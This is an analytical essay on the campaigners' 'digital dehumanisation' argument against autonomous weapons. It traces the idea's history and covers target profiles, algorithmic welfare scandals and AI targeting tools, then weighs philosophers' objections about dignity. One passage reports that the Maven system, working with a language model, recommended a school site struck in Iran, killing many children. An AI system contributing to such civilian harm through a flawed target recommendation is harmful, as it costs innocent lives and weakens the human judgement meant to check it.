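# The Digital Dehumanisation Argument Against Autonomous Weapons

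## What the campaign means by digital dehumanisation, and where the idea came from

Digital dehumanisation is a campaigners' term for reducing people to data and then using that data to make decisions or take actions that harm them. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, uses the idea to argue against certain autonomous weapons. It regards a weapon that selects people from sensor data and attacks them as the extreme case of a practice already familiar from banks, benefit offices and police stations.

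Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012, launched publicly in 2013 and now has more than 300 member organisations. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the British non-profit Article 36 are all on its steering committee, and all contributed to the idea of digital dehumanisation. In its early years, the coalition campaigned for a pre-emptive ban on what it then called "fully autonomous weapons". Today it wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

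An autonomous weapon system uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The person who activates it does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when. A drone is not an autonomous weapon system if a pilot watches a screen and fires its missile.

To follow the argument, readers need a few rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which Maya Brehm summarises in Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019). An attacker may target members of the enemy's armed forces and members of an armed group who have a continuous combat role. Everyone else is a civilian, and an attacker may target civilians directly only while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers are also protected once they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered, are in enemy hands, or are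 defenceless from wounds or sickness. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is protected. Most of these rules concern whom an army may kill, whereas the digital dehumanisation argument concerns the process that picks the target, so it covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

### The definition and its parts

Catherine Connolly, who manages the coalition's research project Automated Decision Research, set out the idea most fully in Stop Killer Robots' short explainer *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (November 2022). In her account, a system first turns a person into data, such as an income, a postcode or a heat signature. A decision or action based on that data then affects the person's life for the worse. The process also "removes or replaces human involvement or responsibility", because automated technology now does what a person used to do and answer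 for. Connolly calls the resulting injury or loss automated harm, a term that covers anything from a refused loan to death.

It is unclear whether the definition includes the loss of human involvement. Connolly mentions it in the sentence after the definition, as an effect of the process. The one-line version on the Stop Killer Robots coalition's theme page, *Digital Dehumanisation*, leaves it out, so a bank clerk who turns down a mortgage after reading a spreadsheet would have digitally dehumanised the applicant. SGI, a Buddhist organisation whose campaigner Hayley Ramsay-Jones hosted the coalition's videos on the subject, published a version that also drops the word "negatively", which would make it cover practically every decision made with a database. The campaign is very unlikely to mean anything this broad, so Connolly's fuller text is the better guide.

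Connolly also concedes that digitising information about people, and automating decisions based on it, is "not always problematic", though it raises the risk of dehumanising them and of causing automated harm. This is sensible, since otherwise the campaign would have to object to harmless automation such as the renewal of library books. But she does not say whether the wrong lies in the result of a decision or in the way the person is treated. Suppose the same lending software scores two applicants and approves one of them. It has handled both as rows of numbers, yet only the refused applicant fits the definition, because only her life has got worse. Better software might cure a wrong that lies in the result, but if the wrong lies in the treatment, the approved applicant has a complaint too. The distinction may not matter much for loans. It matters a great deal for weapons, because a machine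 might correctly pick out a soldier whom the law allows its owner to kill.

### From exam grades to weapons

Connolly places the harms on a scale of severity. Algorithms that award exam grades are near the mild end; Britain scrapped one in August 2020 after a public outcry. A bank's system may refuse a loan based on address, income and debt, along with race, gender or age. Welfare systems can wrongly deny benefits or flag a claimant for fraud, and her notes cite a Swedish case in which a faulty algorithm stopped payments to as many as 70,000 unemployed people. Facial recognition has led police to arrest and jail the wrong person. Autonomous weapons are at the severe end, where the automated harm is injury or death.

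She compares the weapon with a police or border camera. The camera's software uses the distance between a person's eyes and the shape of their face to identify them as someone to arrest, while the weapon matches weight, heat or movement against a stored target profile. The comparison is a little loose, because facial recognition is meant to identify a particular person, whereas a target profile typically describes a type of thing, as Richard Moyes points out in *Target profiles*, an Article 36 discussion paper from August 2019. In that respect the weapon is more like a benefit office's fraud score, which also sorts people into types.

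### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In her notes, Connolly cites Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* on the best-known case of such a score. Working parents in the Netherlands receive a state benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to score each application for likely error or fraud, and a non-Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials checked the highest-scoring files but got no explanation of the scores. They stopped payments and demanded money back, often tens of thousands of euros from families on low incomes. For years they read the law so strictly that a parent who had missed a small contribution could owe the whole year's benefit.

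Estimates in early 2021 put the number of parents wrongly accused at about 26,000, and the count has grown since. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The state promised each victim at least 30,000 euros. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for unlawfully using data on applicants' nationality.

Two parts of the definition clearly fit: a family was reduced to a risk score, and the decisions that followed ruined many families. The part about human involvement is harder to apply, because officials were involved throughout. One of them opened the file, and somebody sent the demand for repayment. But the official handling the file could not see why it had been selected. So the software had replaced human judgement in choosing whom to suspect, while people applying a harsh rule did much of the damage afterwards.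 An office working only on paper, with the same all-or-nothing rule, would have ruined some of the same parents.

In *No Dehumanising Tech*, Laura Nolan, a programmer who resigned from Google over its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, describes a risk assessment tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used to advise officers on whether to detain people. She writes that a change in 2017 made the tool recommend detention for every undocumented immigrant. Officers could override it, but few did, and detentions rose sharply. A tool that gives everyone the same answer makes little use of their individual data. People had set the policy, but the software made it look like the result of a calculation. Nolan is concerned about this kind of cover. "Nothing seems more rational than a recommendation made by a computer", she writes, and she draws on the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who argued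 in *Modernity and the Holocaust* that bureaucracies distance their staff from the effects of their orders.

Both cases suggest that "removes or replaces" has to cover officials who are still in their jobs but no longer really decide. Otherwise, the definition excludes most of the civil examples the campaign relies on. This broader reading may also cover AI targeting support, in which software proposes targets and a human formally approves each strike.

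### Bias and personal data

Campaign members also argue that reducing people to data harms some people more than others. Several made this case in June 2021 at RightsCon, a yearly conference on human rights and technology, in a session that the coalition wrote up as Stop Killer Robots' *RightsCon* (2021). Mutale Nkonde, who directs the group AI for the People, said that biased training data produces "old racism using new machines". Sarah Shoker, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, discussed gender. Armed forces have used the category of the "military-aged male" in targeting, which can count boys as young as 15 as combatants. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected to the very idea of training a machine to tell civilians from combatants the way one might be trained to tell cats from dogs. In her view, this produces crude stereotypes that the machine's makers present as precision.

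Brehm makes a similar complaint about "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with terrorism. Critics have found the categories behind these strikes gendered and racialised. People carried out the strikes, so the bias predates autonomous weapons. But with an autonomous weapon, nobody would be in a position to doubt the category at the moment of firing.

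The campaign has published less of its own work on disability. Nolan mentions exam-monitoring software that drew attention to students' disabilities, and welfare systems that shut out claimants who cannot manage a complicated online form. On weapons, Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people* (2023) refers readers to a 2022 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross* on the rights of persons with disabilities. The worry is presumably that a sensor system built around typical bodies may misread a crutch or an unusual gait.

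Personal data is part of the argument because every target profile has to be built from data. Connolly asks what existing data a weapon's profile is based on, and much of the coalition's video series is about privacy, facial recognition and police surveillance. Nolan quotes Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. This is close to the campaign's own principle, but the regulation does not govern armies at war.

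### Where the idea came from

The argument is several years older than the phrase. In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro published an article on banning autonomous weapons whose title ends with the words "the dehumanization of lethal decision-making". He argued that IHL implicitly requires a human being to make the decision to use lethal force, and forbids delegating it to an automated process. In his view, a death without such a decision is arbitrary, whoever the victim is, and so violates the right to life. The dehumanization in Asaro's title is the removal of the human being from the decision. Other writers added the idea that the victim becomes something less than human.

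Within a year, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur (independent expert) on unlawful killings, reported Asaro's point to the Human Rights Council and built a moral argument on it. Heyns (2013) argued in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that a human being somewhere has to make the decision to kill and take responsibility for each life lost. He asked readers to assume the best case for autonomous weapons, in which they obey IHL and on average save lives, and then to consider whether letting them decide whom to kill would still be wrong, even when the target is an enemy fighter. If it would, he thought, nothing else could justify using them. He also borrowed the philosopher Robert Sparrow's image of people exterminated like vermin and added one of his own, the "mechanized pesticide". Despite this strong language, he recommended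 only that states adopt national moratoria while the world considered the question.

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, extended the argument beyond the battlefield. Police could use the same weapons against criminals or protesters, and human rights law, which governs policing, is generally stricter about killing than IHL. Connolly's explainer later extended the argument to policing and borders too. The two-page chapter on dignity in *Shaking the Foundations* relies heavily on Heyns, but adds that an inanimate machine cannot comprehend the value of a life or what it means to lose one, so letting it decide to take one conflicts with the respect each person deserves.

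Others had meanwhile focused on the victim. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, quoted in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), drew on Kant's principle that nobody may treat a human being as a mere thing. They wrote that to program a robot to kill a human is to treat a rational being "as if it were ...". By April 2016 Heyns was telling diplomats in Geneva that the people in a weapon's sights "become zeros and ones". He developed the image the following year in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, writing that the weapon reduces its targets to digits and to objects for destruction. He compared its use with a mandatory death sentence, in which a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and no judge considers the individual.

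In the 2017 article, Heyns also linked autonomous weapons to administrative decisions made with algorithms, several years before the campaign came to rely on that link. He observed that algorithms already influenced who got credit, what tax people paid and who received social benefits, and that autonomous weapons raised the same question about handing power to machines, perhaps in its starkest form. He did not condemn all autonomy, and saw no violation of life or dignity where humans kept meaningful control over the use of force.

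In 2019, Article 36 supplied an account the argument still lacked, of how a weapon reduces people to data. Moyes argued that a weapon using target profiles attacks the source of certain sensor readings, rather than people as another human would understand them, and so people are "reduced to certain data points and then killed or injured". He applied this to both soldiers and civilians. Three months later, Brehm distinguished between targeting the wrong people and targeting people wrongly, a distinction that the campaign's less careful writing often blurs. Failing to recognise a surrender is an example of the first, and better sensors might make it less common. The second covers objections to the process of killing itself, whatever its results. Moyes's objection is of this second kind, so greater accuracy would not resolve it.

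The phrase seems to have entered the campaign's writing around the start of 2021, though others may well have put the two words together before. Early that year Isabelle Jones, the coalition's outreach manager, wrote an essay called *Digital Dehumanisation*, which has much of the wording Connolly later used, including the removal or replacement of human responsibility. Jones wrote that killer robots would not see people and that "they would be processed". Nolan's undated post could have come before or after Jones's essay. It mentions the pandemic, and it must predate the RightsCon panel of June 2021, which took its account of the term from it.

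Accounts of digital dehumanisation differ on how it relates to autonomous weapons. Jones wrote about the weapons and called them its "ultimate manifestation". Nolan began with welfare, work and exams, and concluded that autonomous weapons are the "only logical end" of the trend. That prediction is doubtful, since a government can automate its benefit office without ever building such a weapon. Amnesty International (2021) instead described autonomous weapons as intensifying the digital dehumanisation of society. Connolly makes neither forecast in her explainer. She claims only that the same kind of thing happens at both ends of her scale and is far worse at one end, which is easier to defend.

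With the explainer, the phrase became its own campaign, which the coalition launched on 7 December 2022 with six videos for the public and lawmakers. A partner group, writing for Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the idea because it could also engage people working on labour rights or state surveillance. In February 2023 the coalition made digital dehumanisation a central theme of its global conference in Costa Rica. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023) reports that 68 campaigners from 29 countries took part. Later that month, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which calls for human control over the use of force to prevent the "further dehumanization of warfare". Heyns had used nearly the same wording in 2013, before anyone in the campaign had added "digital".

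## How the argument works when the decision is to kill

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it runs without them. Its sensors take readings of heat, shape, weight, sound or movement within a fixed area and period. Software compares the readings with a target profile, the stored pattern that represents a target, and a match triggers force without anyone looking at the readings first. Richard Moyes calls this the "sensor-analysis-force process" in Article 36's *Target profiles*.

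The process does not need a computer. Moyes's simplest example is the anti-personnel landmine, whose sensor is a pressure plate and whose analysis is the compression of a spring. Its target profile might be any weight above 10 kg. An anti-vehicle mine works the same way, with a threshold nearer 150 kg. Other existing weapons respond to the heat shape of a tank, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile. Future profiles could combine several kinds of sensor data.

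A profile only approximates what the user wants to hit. An army lays anti-personnel mines against enemy soldiers, but anything that weighs more than 10 kg can set them off, including farmers and cows. A narrower profile would spare more farmers and cows but might miss more soldiers. Moyes therefore argues that commanders have to know what else will match the profile in the place where the weapon operates. His example is a weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines in general. In an area with, say, nine civilian lorries and one military one, a single shot would probably hit a civilian lorry, even if the sensors worked perfectly. With machine learning, people may also be unable to work out which features of an object trigger a match.

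*Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), from the coalition's research project, Automated Decision Research, quotes the ICRC's description of the result as one in which it is "the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike". The victim does not choose to trigger it. The user may have activated the weapon with great care, but that decision concerned a type of target, an area and a length of time. Whether the weapon kills a particular man depends on whether he later walks past its sensor.

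### The argument in steps

Pieced together from Article 36's two papers of 2019, the 2023 briefing and Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon that targets people applies force to whatever matches its target profile, and no human examines the match first.
2. A target profile contains only patterns of sensor data.
3. So the weapon kills a person for producing certain readings, and no human being considers that person at the time.
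4. Human dignity requires that whoever takes a life consider the victim as an individual, which only someone who understands the value of a life can do.
5. So killing people with such a weapon violates their dignity, even when the law allows an attacker to kill them.
6. States should therefore prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

The first three steps describe a machine, and anyone who accepts the definition of an autonomous weapon can accept most of them. Step 4 makes the main moral claim, and most of the philosophical criticism is about that step.

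The move from 5 to 6 also needs a further premise. An affront to dignity might be acceptable if the weapons saved enough lives, so the campaign has to hold that the affront outweighs such benefits. Maya Brehm holds something like this in Article 36's *Targeting people*, where she calls at least some of the concerns "overriding considerations". In the podcast *Machines not targeting people* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi 2021), her colleague Moyes says that existing law does not straightforwardly require a ban. He wants one on moral grounds, and also as a precaution against biased data and against software that fixes labels such as "combatant" in place. Whether someone is a lawful target can change in a moment, and he thinks people should keep making that judgement afresh each time.

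### Three claims that need separating

The campaign's texts tend to conflate three complaints. The first is that the machine will misclassify people and so kill the wrong ones. The second is that no human decides whether to kill the particular person. The third is that processing a person as an object wrongs them even when the classification is right.

The 2023 briefing moves in a single sentence from the difficulty of telling combatants from civilians to the violation of human dignity, as if the weapon violated dignity because it sorted people poorly. Stop Killer Robots complains on its website that machines see people as "just another piece of code", which is an objection to objectification, but a line later it describes digital dehumanisation as "when machines decide, not people", which concerns the lack of a human decision.

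Distinguishing these complaints matters because different facts would answer each one. Good test results would count against the claim that the weapons misclassify people. Putting a human back in charge of each strike would address the complaint that no person makes the decision to kill. Neither would necessarily satisfy someone who objects to processing people as data at all.

Brehm's division between targeting the wrong people and targeting people wrongly only partly separates the complaints. On the wrong people, she writes that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a valid target, even alongside data on clothing, gestures, height and location. Her category of targeting people wrongly contains both of the remaining complaints. She writes there that killing has to be done for reasons that a responsible human holds and can later explain, which is about the missing decision.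 She also writes that an autonomous weapon fails to take account of people as fellow human beings, which is closer to objectification.

Human Rights Watch states most plainly that the case does not depend on mistakes. Its 2025 report supposes that weapons "could feasibly make no errors in outcomes", which it considers extremely unlikely, and maintains that the dignity concerns would remain. It gives three reasons: nobody can program a machine to value a human life, machines have no compassion to restrain them, and their software reduces people to data points. The first two reasons concern who or what decides. Only the third concerns objectification, and even there Human Rights Watch soon returns to the lack of a human decision. It argues that developers turn future targets into data long before any life is at stake, so nobody considers the individual then or at the moment of attack.

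### Four encounters with one profile

Suppose an army sets up a weapon beside a track with the target profile "upright, warm, carrying a long object". The person who comes along the track could be an enemy fighter with a rifle, the same fighter surrendering with the rifle held above his head, a farmer with a hoe, or a villager who walks with a crutch. Now suppose engineers replace the profile with a perfect classifier, which never mistakes a protected person for a lawful target.

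| Encounter | Lawful target? | Crude profile | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed fighter | Yes | Fires | Fires |
| Same fighter, surrendering | No | Fires | Does not fire |
| Farmer with a hoe | No | Fires | Does not fire |
| Villager with a crutch | No | Fires | Does not fire |

With the crude profile, all three complaints apply, and the weapon is wrong three times out of four.

With a perfect classifier, the farmer and the villager are no longer misclassified. They also fall outside the campaign's definition of digital dehumanisation, which requires some harm. The sensors still turn them into patterns, and being checked by a weapon every morning on the way to the fields could reasonably count as a harm in itself. But they are alive, and most people would think this resolves most of their complaint.

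The law allowed the army to kill the armed fighter, but the complaint about the missing decision still applies, because nobody considered him. A soldier in the same place might have called on him to surrender, or let him go. Brehm stresses that people who decide on an attack can choose not to carry it out, even against someone who fits the description of a valid target. The perfect classifier would apply that description correctly but leave no room for that choice.

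It is harder to say whether the objectification charge still holds. To tell whether a fighter is surrendering, the classifier would have to use his posture, his gestures, what happened a minute earlier and probably something about his intentions. The more it uses, the odder it is to say that it reduces him to a few data points. A landmine, which registers only his weight, does that far more brutally. The campaign could answer that even a longer list of readings leaves out the worth of his life. That seems right, but a human reading the same list could supply what is missing, so the answer relies heavily on no human making the decision.

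Brehm would probably reject the supposition. She criticises "imaginary techno-fixes", unspecified future technology that will supposedly solve every difficulty. In her view, applying a concept such as direct participation in hostilities requires judgement in context, and there is no correct answer for a computer to find. This is persuasive about hard cases, such as a civilian who carries ammunition for one side, but less so about a farmer with a hoe. It also makes the case against autonomous weapons depend again on what machines will be able to do, which the dignity claim was supposed to avoid.

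An army could also reduce errors by clearing civilians out of an area before using the weapon there. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 objects that wounded soldiers may still be in the area, and that civilians who fail to leave may be blamed for their own deaths. She adds that the dehumanisation objection stands even if no civilian is present. Minor and colleagues also report that buyers of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun able to fire without human input, asked its maker to require a human command first because they worried it might make a mistake. Their concern was misclassification, so a perfect classifier would presumably have reassured them.

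### When a human approves each strike

AI targeting support is a useful test because software processes people as data but a human still approves the attack. If the only wrong is that no human decides to kill, genuine human approval should remove it.

Lavender is one of four digital tools that Human Rights Watch (2024) examined in its work on Israel's war in Gaza. It rates people there by their suspected affiliation with Palestinian armed groups, so that the Israeli military can label them as targets. The Stop Killer Robots coalition says in *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* that the ratings reportedly draw on communication patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address.

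How officers used the ratings is less certain. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) summarises the main account, from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Lavender reportedly produced tens of thousands of names. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each before a strike and in many cases checked only that the target was male, although they knew that some of the identifications were wrong. The coalition gives the error rate as 10%. One officer reportedly said that he added nothing beyond a rubber stamp. In a reply quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), the Israeli military describes its information systems as "merely tools for analysts". It is also unclear how many deaths to attribute to the software. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, points out that the destruction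 in Gaza might have been the same without AI, and that nobody can now find out.

The American system used in Iran is a different case. The US-led air campaign that began on 28 February 2026 relied on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, the project that led Laura Nolan to leave Google. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven combines radar, imagery and intercepted communications in a single picture and, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, can generate target lists by type and rank them. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 connected with industry. These are mostly sites and equipment, although the lists could also cover senior commanders. The US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans would always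 make the final decisions on what to shoot.

On the first day of the campaign, an American strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. The Trump administration at first blamed Iran without offering evidence, Chatham House notes. The building had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. By September 2026, Bloomberg was reporting that old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed, according to officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, from the newsletter Erfan (2026), repeats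 the review's findings, but its headline goes well beyond them. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), but the role of AI is still unresolved.

Advocates of Maven say it makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for this. Even if Shabibi is right, the finding is about the system's results, so it is more relevant to the complaint about misclassification than to the other two.

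### The data or the missing decision

Stop Killer Robots accepts that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a human makes and carries out the decision to strike. It still calls the system an example of digital dehumanisation, arguing that ranking Gaza's population by behaviour reduces people to data points. It lists the loss of meaningful human control as a separate problem. This suggests that it objects to the processing itself, whoever approves the strike.

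Stop Killer Robots gives a broader account in its later *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025). It argues that bringing AI into decisions to use force against people "contributes to digital dehumanisation", and that strikes with only nominal human approval "do not sit far from" autonomous ones. This account would cover the Iran campaign wherever Maven's lists named people, but it fits the Minab strike rather badly. The military had an outdated record of a building, and as far as anyone has reported, no software had profiled the children. They died because the site was misclassified, and possibly because the officers who approved the strike checked too little.

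If the data were the whole problem, an hour's careful review would not make Lavender acceptable, since the man would still be on the list because of his phone contacts. The objection would also apply to paper files, from which intelligence officers chose targets long before AI. The campaign does not seem to go that far, since it joins Human Rights Watch in calling for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until there are guarantees of informed deliberation, human control and suitable data. Because the moratorium could end once those guarantees exist, it implies that a computer's rating may sometimes inform a decision to kill.

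But the missing decision does not fully explain Article 36's position either. Article 36 wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that sense people, while leaving those that sense vehicles to other rules on human control. If an autonomous weapon destroys a tank, the crew die without anyone having decided about them individually, as an infantryman would. To treat the infantryman's case as special, Article 36 has to think that using a pattern of sensor data to stand for a human being is particularly bad.

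The most plausible reading is probably that data become dehumanising when they replace a decision, so that nobody able to refuse considers the person behind them. On this reading, Lavender is a clear case if +972's description is accurate, but may not be one if the Israeli military's is. Human approval does not by itself show that anyone considered the person. A joint statement the coalition signed in June 2026, described in CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*, warns that keeping a "human in the loop" can become a formality when software produces targets too fast for anyone to review. Human Rights Watch adds that an army that chooses such a fast system cannot use lack of time to excuse a failure to check.

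## What military ethicists and philosophers object, and the replies

Almost all the published criticism concerns the older claim that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. Most of it appeared between 2015 and 2019, before the campaign adopted the phrase "digital dehumanisation", and the critics are usually answering Heyns, Asaro or Human Rights Watch. Their criticism still applies because the campaign also relies on dignity to explain why it is wrong to turn people into data and then kill them. One critic, Zając (2020), treated objectification as a separate argument in *Bez prawa do litości*, a Polish review. Zając concluded that only a machine's lack of mercy gave a valid dignity argument that did not reduce to another objection, and that even this argument was too weak to justify a global ban.

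The critics include philosophers, a military ethicist, an international lawyer and a political scientist who once worked for the Pentagon. Some would accept a ban for other reasons.

### A vague word

The philosopher Patrick Lin complained in Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) that there is little consensus on what dignity means. He added that people sometimes happily give up their dignity, for instance when they let airport staff search them like criminal suspects. Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, objected in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that the idea is recent. The US Constitution does not mention human dignity, and the abolitionists hardly used the term in its modern sense. A recent idea can still be right, but the abolitionists condemned slavery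 without the term, so opponents of autonomous weapons might not need it either.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has a more precise objection, which the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey details in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). He thinks writers stretch dignity to cover all of morality, or use it simply to express revulsion. For him, dignity belongs to individuals and protects a short list of things, including freedom from severe humiliation, a minimum of free choice and a bearable life. When he asks whose dignity an autonomous weapon would injure, he sets soldiers aside because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. He thinks civilians have a better case, since living under an unpredictable machine could cause dread severe enough to violate their dignity, but a remotely controlled missile can cause the same dread.

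Birnbacher's argument about soldiers is too hasty. Conscripts often cannot opt out. Volunteers who accept the risk of dying in a war have not agreed to every way of dying in it, and the law protects them, like conscripts, from poison gas.

Sharkey supports a ban but accepts much of this criticism. She concludes that autonomous weapons compromise human dignity, but that other weapons do too, and that people understand dignity in too many ways for a ban to rest on it alone. She writes that dignity is one reason among many, and "not the most compelling". She is most convinced by the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants and do not understand what people are doing or why.

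Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by contrast, want campaigners to put dignity first. They share Sharkey's doubts about the machines, but think that an argument built on those doubts could stop holding as the technology improves. Such an argument also implies that armies may use the weapons against soldiers as long as civilians come to no harm, a conclusion they reject. They also respond to the objection that dignity is vague, arguing that the law of war already depends on ideas as unclear as "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering".

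The comparison is fair up to a point. But military lawyers have decades of practice with proportionality, and there is no agreement on which ways of killing a soldier are undignified. This vagueness weakens the argument for the campaign's proposed rule more than the rule itself, which concerns autonomous weapons that target people. A treaty would not have to define dignity, and a lawyer could apply the rule without a theory of human worth.

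Another of Baker's objections does affect the rule. He expects armies to prefer weapons that can work either autonomously or under remote control. When such a weapon kills someone, only its operators will know which mode it was in, so everyone else can say only that it may have violated the victim's dignity. Baker calls this awkward, and admits that an invisible violation is still a violation, as when a peeping Tom is never caught. The problem is verification, which any rule about autonomy would face, including one meant only to protect civilians.

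### Shells, mines and machines

War was impersonal long before autonomous weapons. In *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?* (2016), Adam Saxton, then a research intern at a Washington think tank, asks whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the First World War died with more dignity than soldiers whom an autonomous gun might kill in a future war. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz adds the examples of the nearly 60,000 British casualties on the first day of the Somme and the firebombing of Tokyo, and suspects that the dignity argument "may romanticize warfare". Bernhard Koch asks in *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* whether precise weapons that kill at once might even be better than cruder ones that killed slowly.

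Artillery is the hardest comparison for the campaign. A gunner who fires at a map reference may never see the people there, let alone consider each of them as an individual. If dignity requires that whoever takes a life consider the victim individually, most shelling violates it, yet the campaign is not trying to ban artillery. The campaign could require only that someone consider the attack as a whole, but a commander who activates an autonomous weapon does that too. Baker makes this argument in a 2022 book, holding that the machine carries out a human's decision to use it, so nobody has handed over the decision to kill. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz summarise his argument and then dispute it in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023).

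The gunner, or the observer who directs him, believes that the enemy is at that spot now, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly where or when it will fire. This difference in knowledge is real, but it is one of degree. It is small for a missile that searches for landing craft off one beach and large for a drone that searches for people across a province for a week. Horowitz similarly sees little new threat to dignity in autonomous munitions and more in aircraft that choose their own targets.

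Mines are an easier case for the campaign, because nobody considers the person who steps on one. An opponent of autonomous weapons can agree that mines also offend dignity, and add that a 1997 treaty already bans anti-personnel mines. Rosert and Sauer note that campaigners won that treaty largely by arguing that mines cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. But Robert Sparrow points out in *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016) that an army can mark a minefield and fence civilians out. Anyone who still objects to the fenced minefield needs another reason, which could be dignity. Many people will not object much, though. Horowitz thinks that a clearly labelled electric fence raises no ethical problem in a place where any intruder is almost certainly hostile.

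Daniel Lim, in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), asks what moral difference there could be between a human attacker and a machine. As he presents the dignity argument, killing people with an autonomous weapon is disrespectful, killing people disrespectfully is wrong, and so killing people with an autonomous weapon is wrong. The argument is valid, but its first premise assumes what the weapons' opponents have to prove. They need to name something that humans have and machines lack, and show that killing without it is disrespectful.

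Lim spends most of his paper on emotion, on the theory that only someone who can feel loss can grasp what it means to kill. He finds four weaknesses in this:

- Victims may not care what their killer feels. Lim has doubts about this point himself, because people can suffer an indignity without noticing, like the hero of *The Truman Show*, whose whole life is a television programme.
- Some soldiers lack the right emotions, and soldiers in the middle of a fight rarely have time to feel the gravity of what they are doing.
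- Emotion can make matters worse. It may have contributed to the mistake of an American helicopter gunner in Iraq in 2007, who took a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people.
- Machines might one day have emotions too. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, recasts the whole objection as one about machines without consciousness killing beings who have it, and on that version a conscious machine would presumably escape it.

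The objection about soldiers in combat seems the most damaging, because the campaign's argument requires the killer to actually consider the victim. Renic and Schwarz reply that humans often fail to meet this standard, but machines are incapable of meeting it. A soldier who usually fires without thinking may still hold his fire once, and that possibility matters to the person he is aiming at. How much it matters depends on how often soldiers hold their fire, which is an empirical question.

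*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022) argues that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always offends dignity. The second condition seems too strict. If poison gas also offends dignity, that is no reason to permit another weapon that does. But supporters of a ban still need to explain why the shell is different.

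*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by the philosophers Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, treats soldiers as parties to an implicit contract. Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a life. The paper argues that a machine has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality, so a commander cannot pass his permission to kill on to it. A gunner who fires a shell keeps that permission, because the shell is only his tool. This is the best answer to Lim among these papers, but it depends on a theory of war that other philosophers dispute, and it helps little with policing and borders, where no such contract exists. It also does not depend on whether the weapon reduces people to data.

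The lawyer Dan Saxon, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), thinks the weapons injure the dignity of the living rather than the dead. He argues that the law of war has never required an army to give a reason to the people it kills, and that international courts treat killing and outrages on dignity as separate wrongs. In 2001, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that murder is not in itself an outrage on personal dignity. But how courts define crimes does not settle the moral question. Saxon also acknowledges in a note that Germany's Constitutional Court ties dignity to the right to life.

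Saxon does argue that autonomous weapons injure the people who use them. People develop judgement by exercising it, he says, and autonomous fighting will be too fast for them to reflect or step in. By handing such decisions to machines, they give up part of what makes them responsible persons. If he is right, his argument strongly supports human control but gives little support to a special rule about weapons that target people, since air defences that fight missiles at machine speed could weaken a commander's judgement just as badly.

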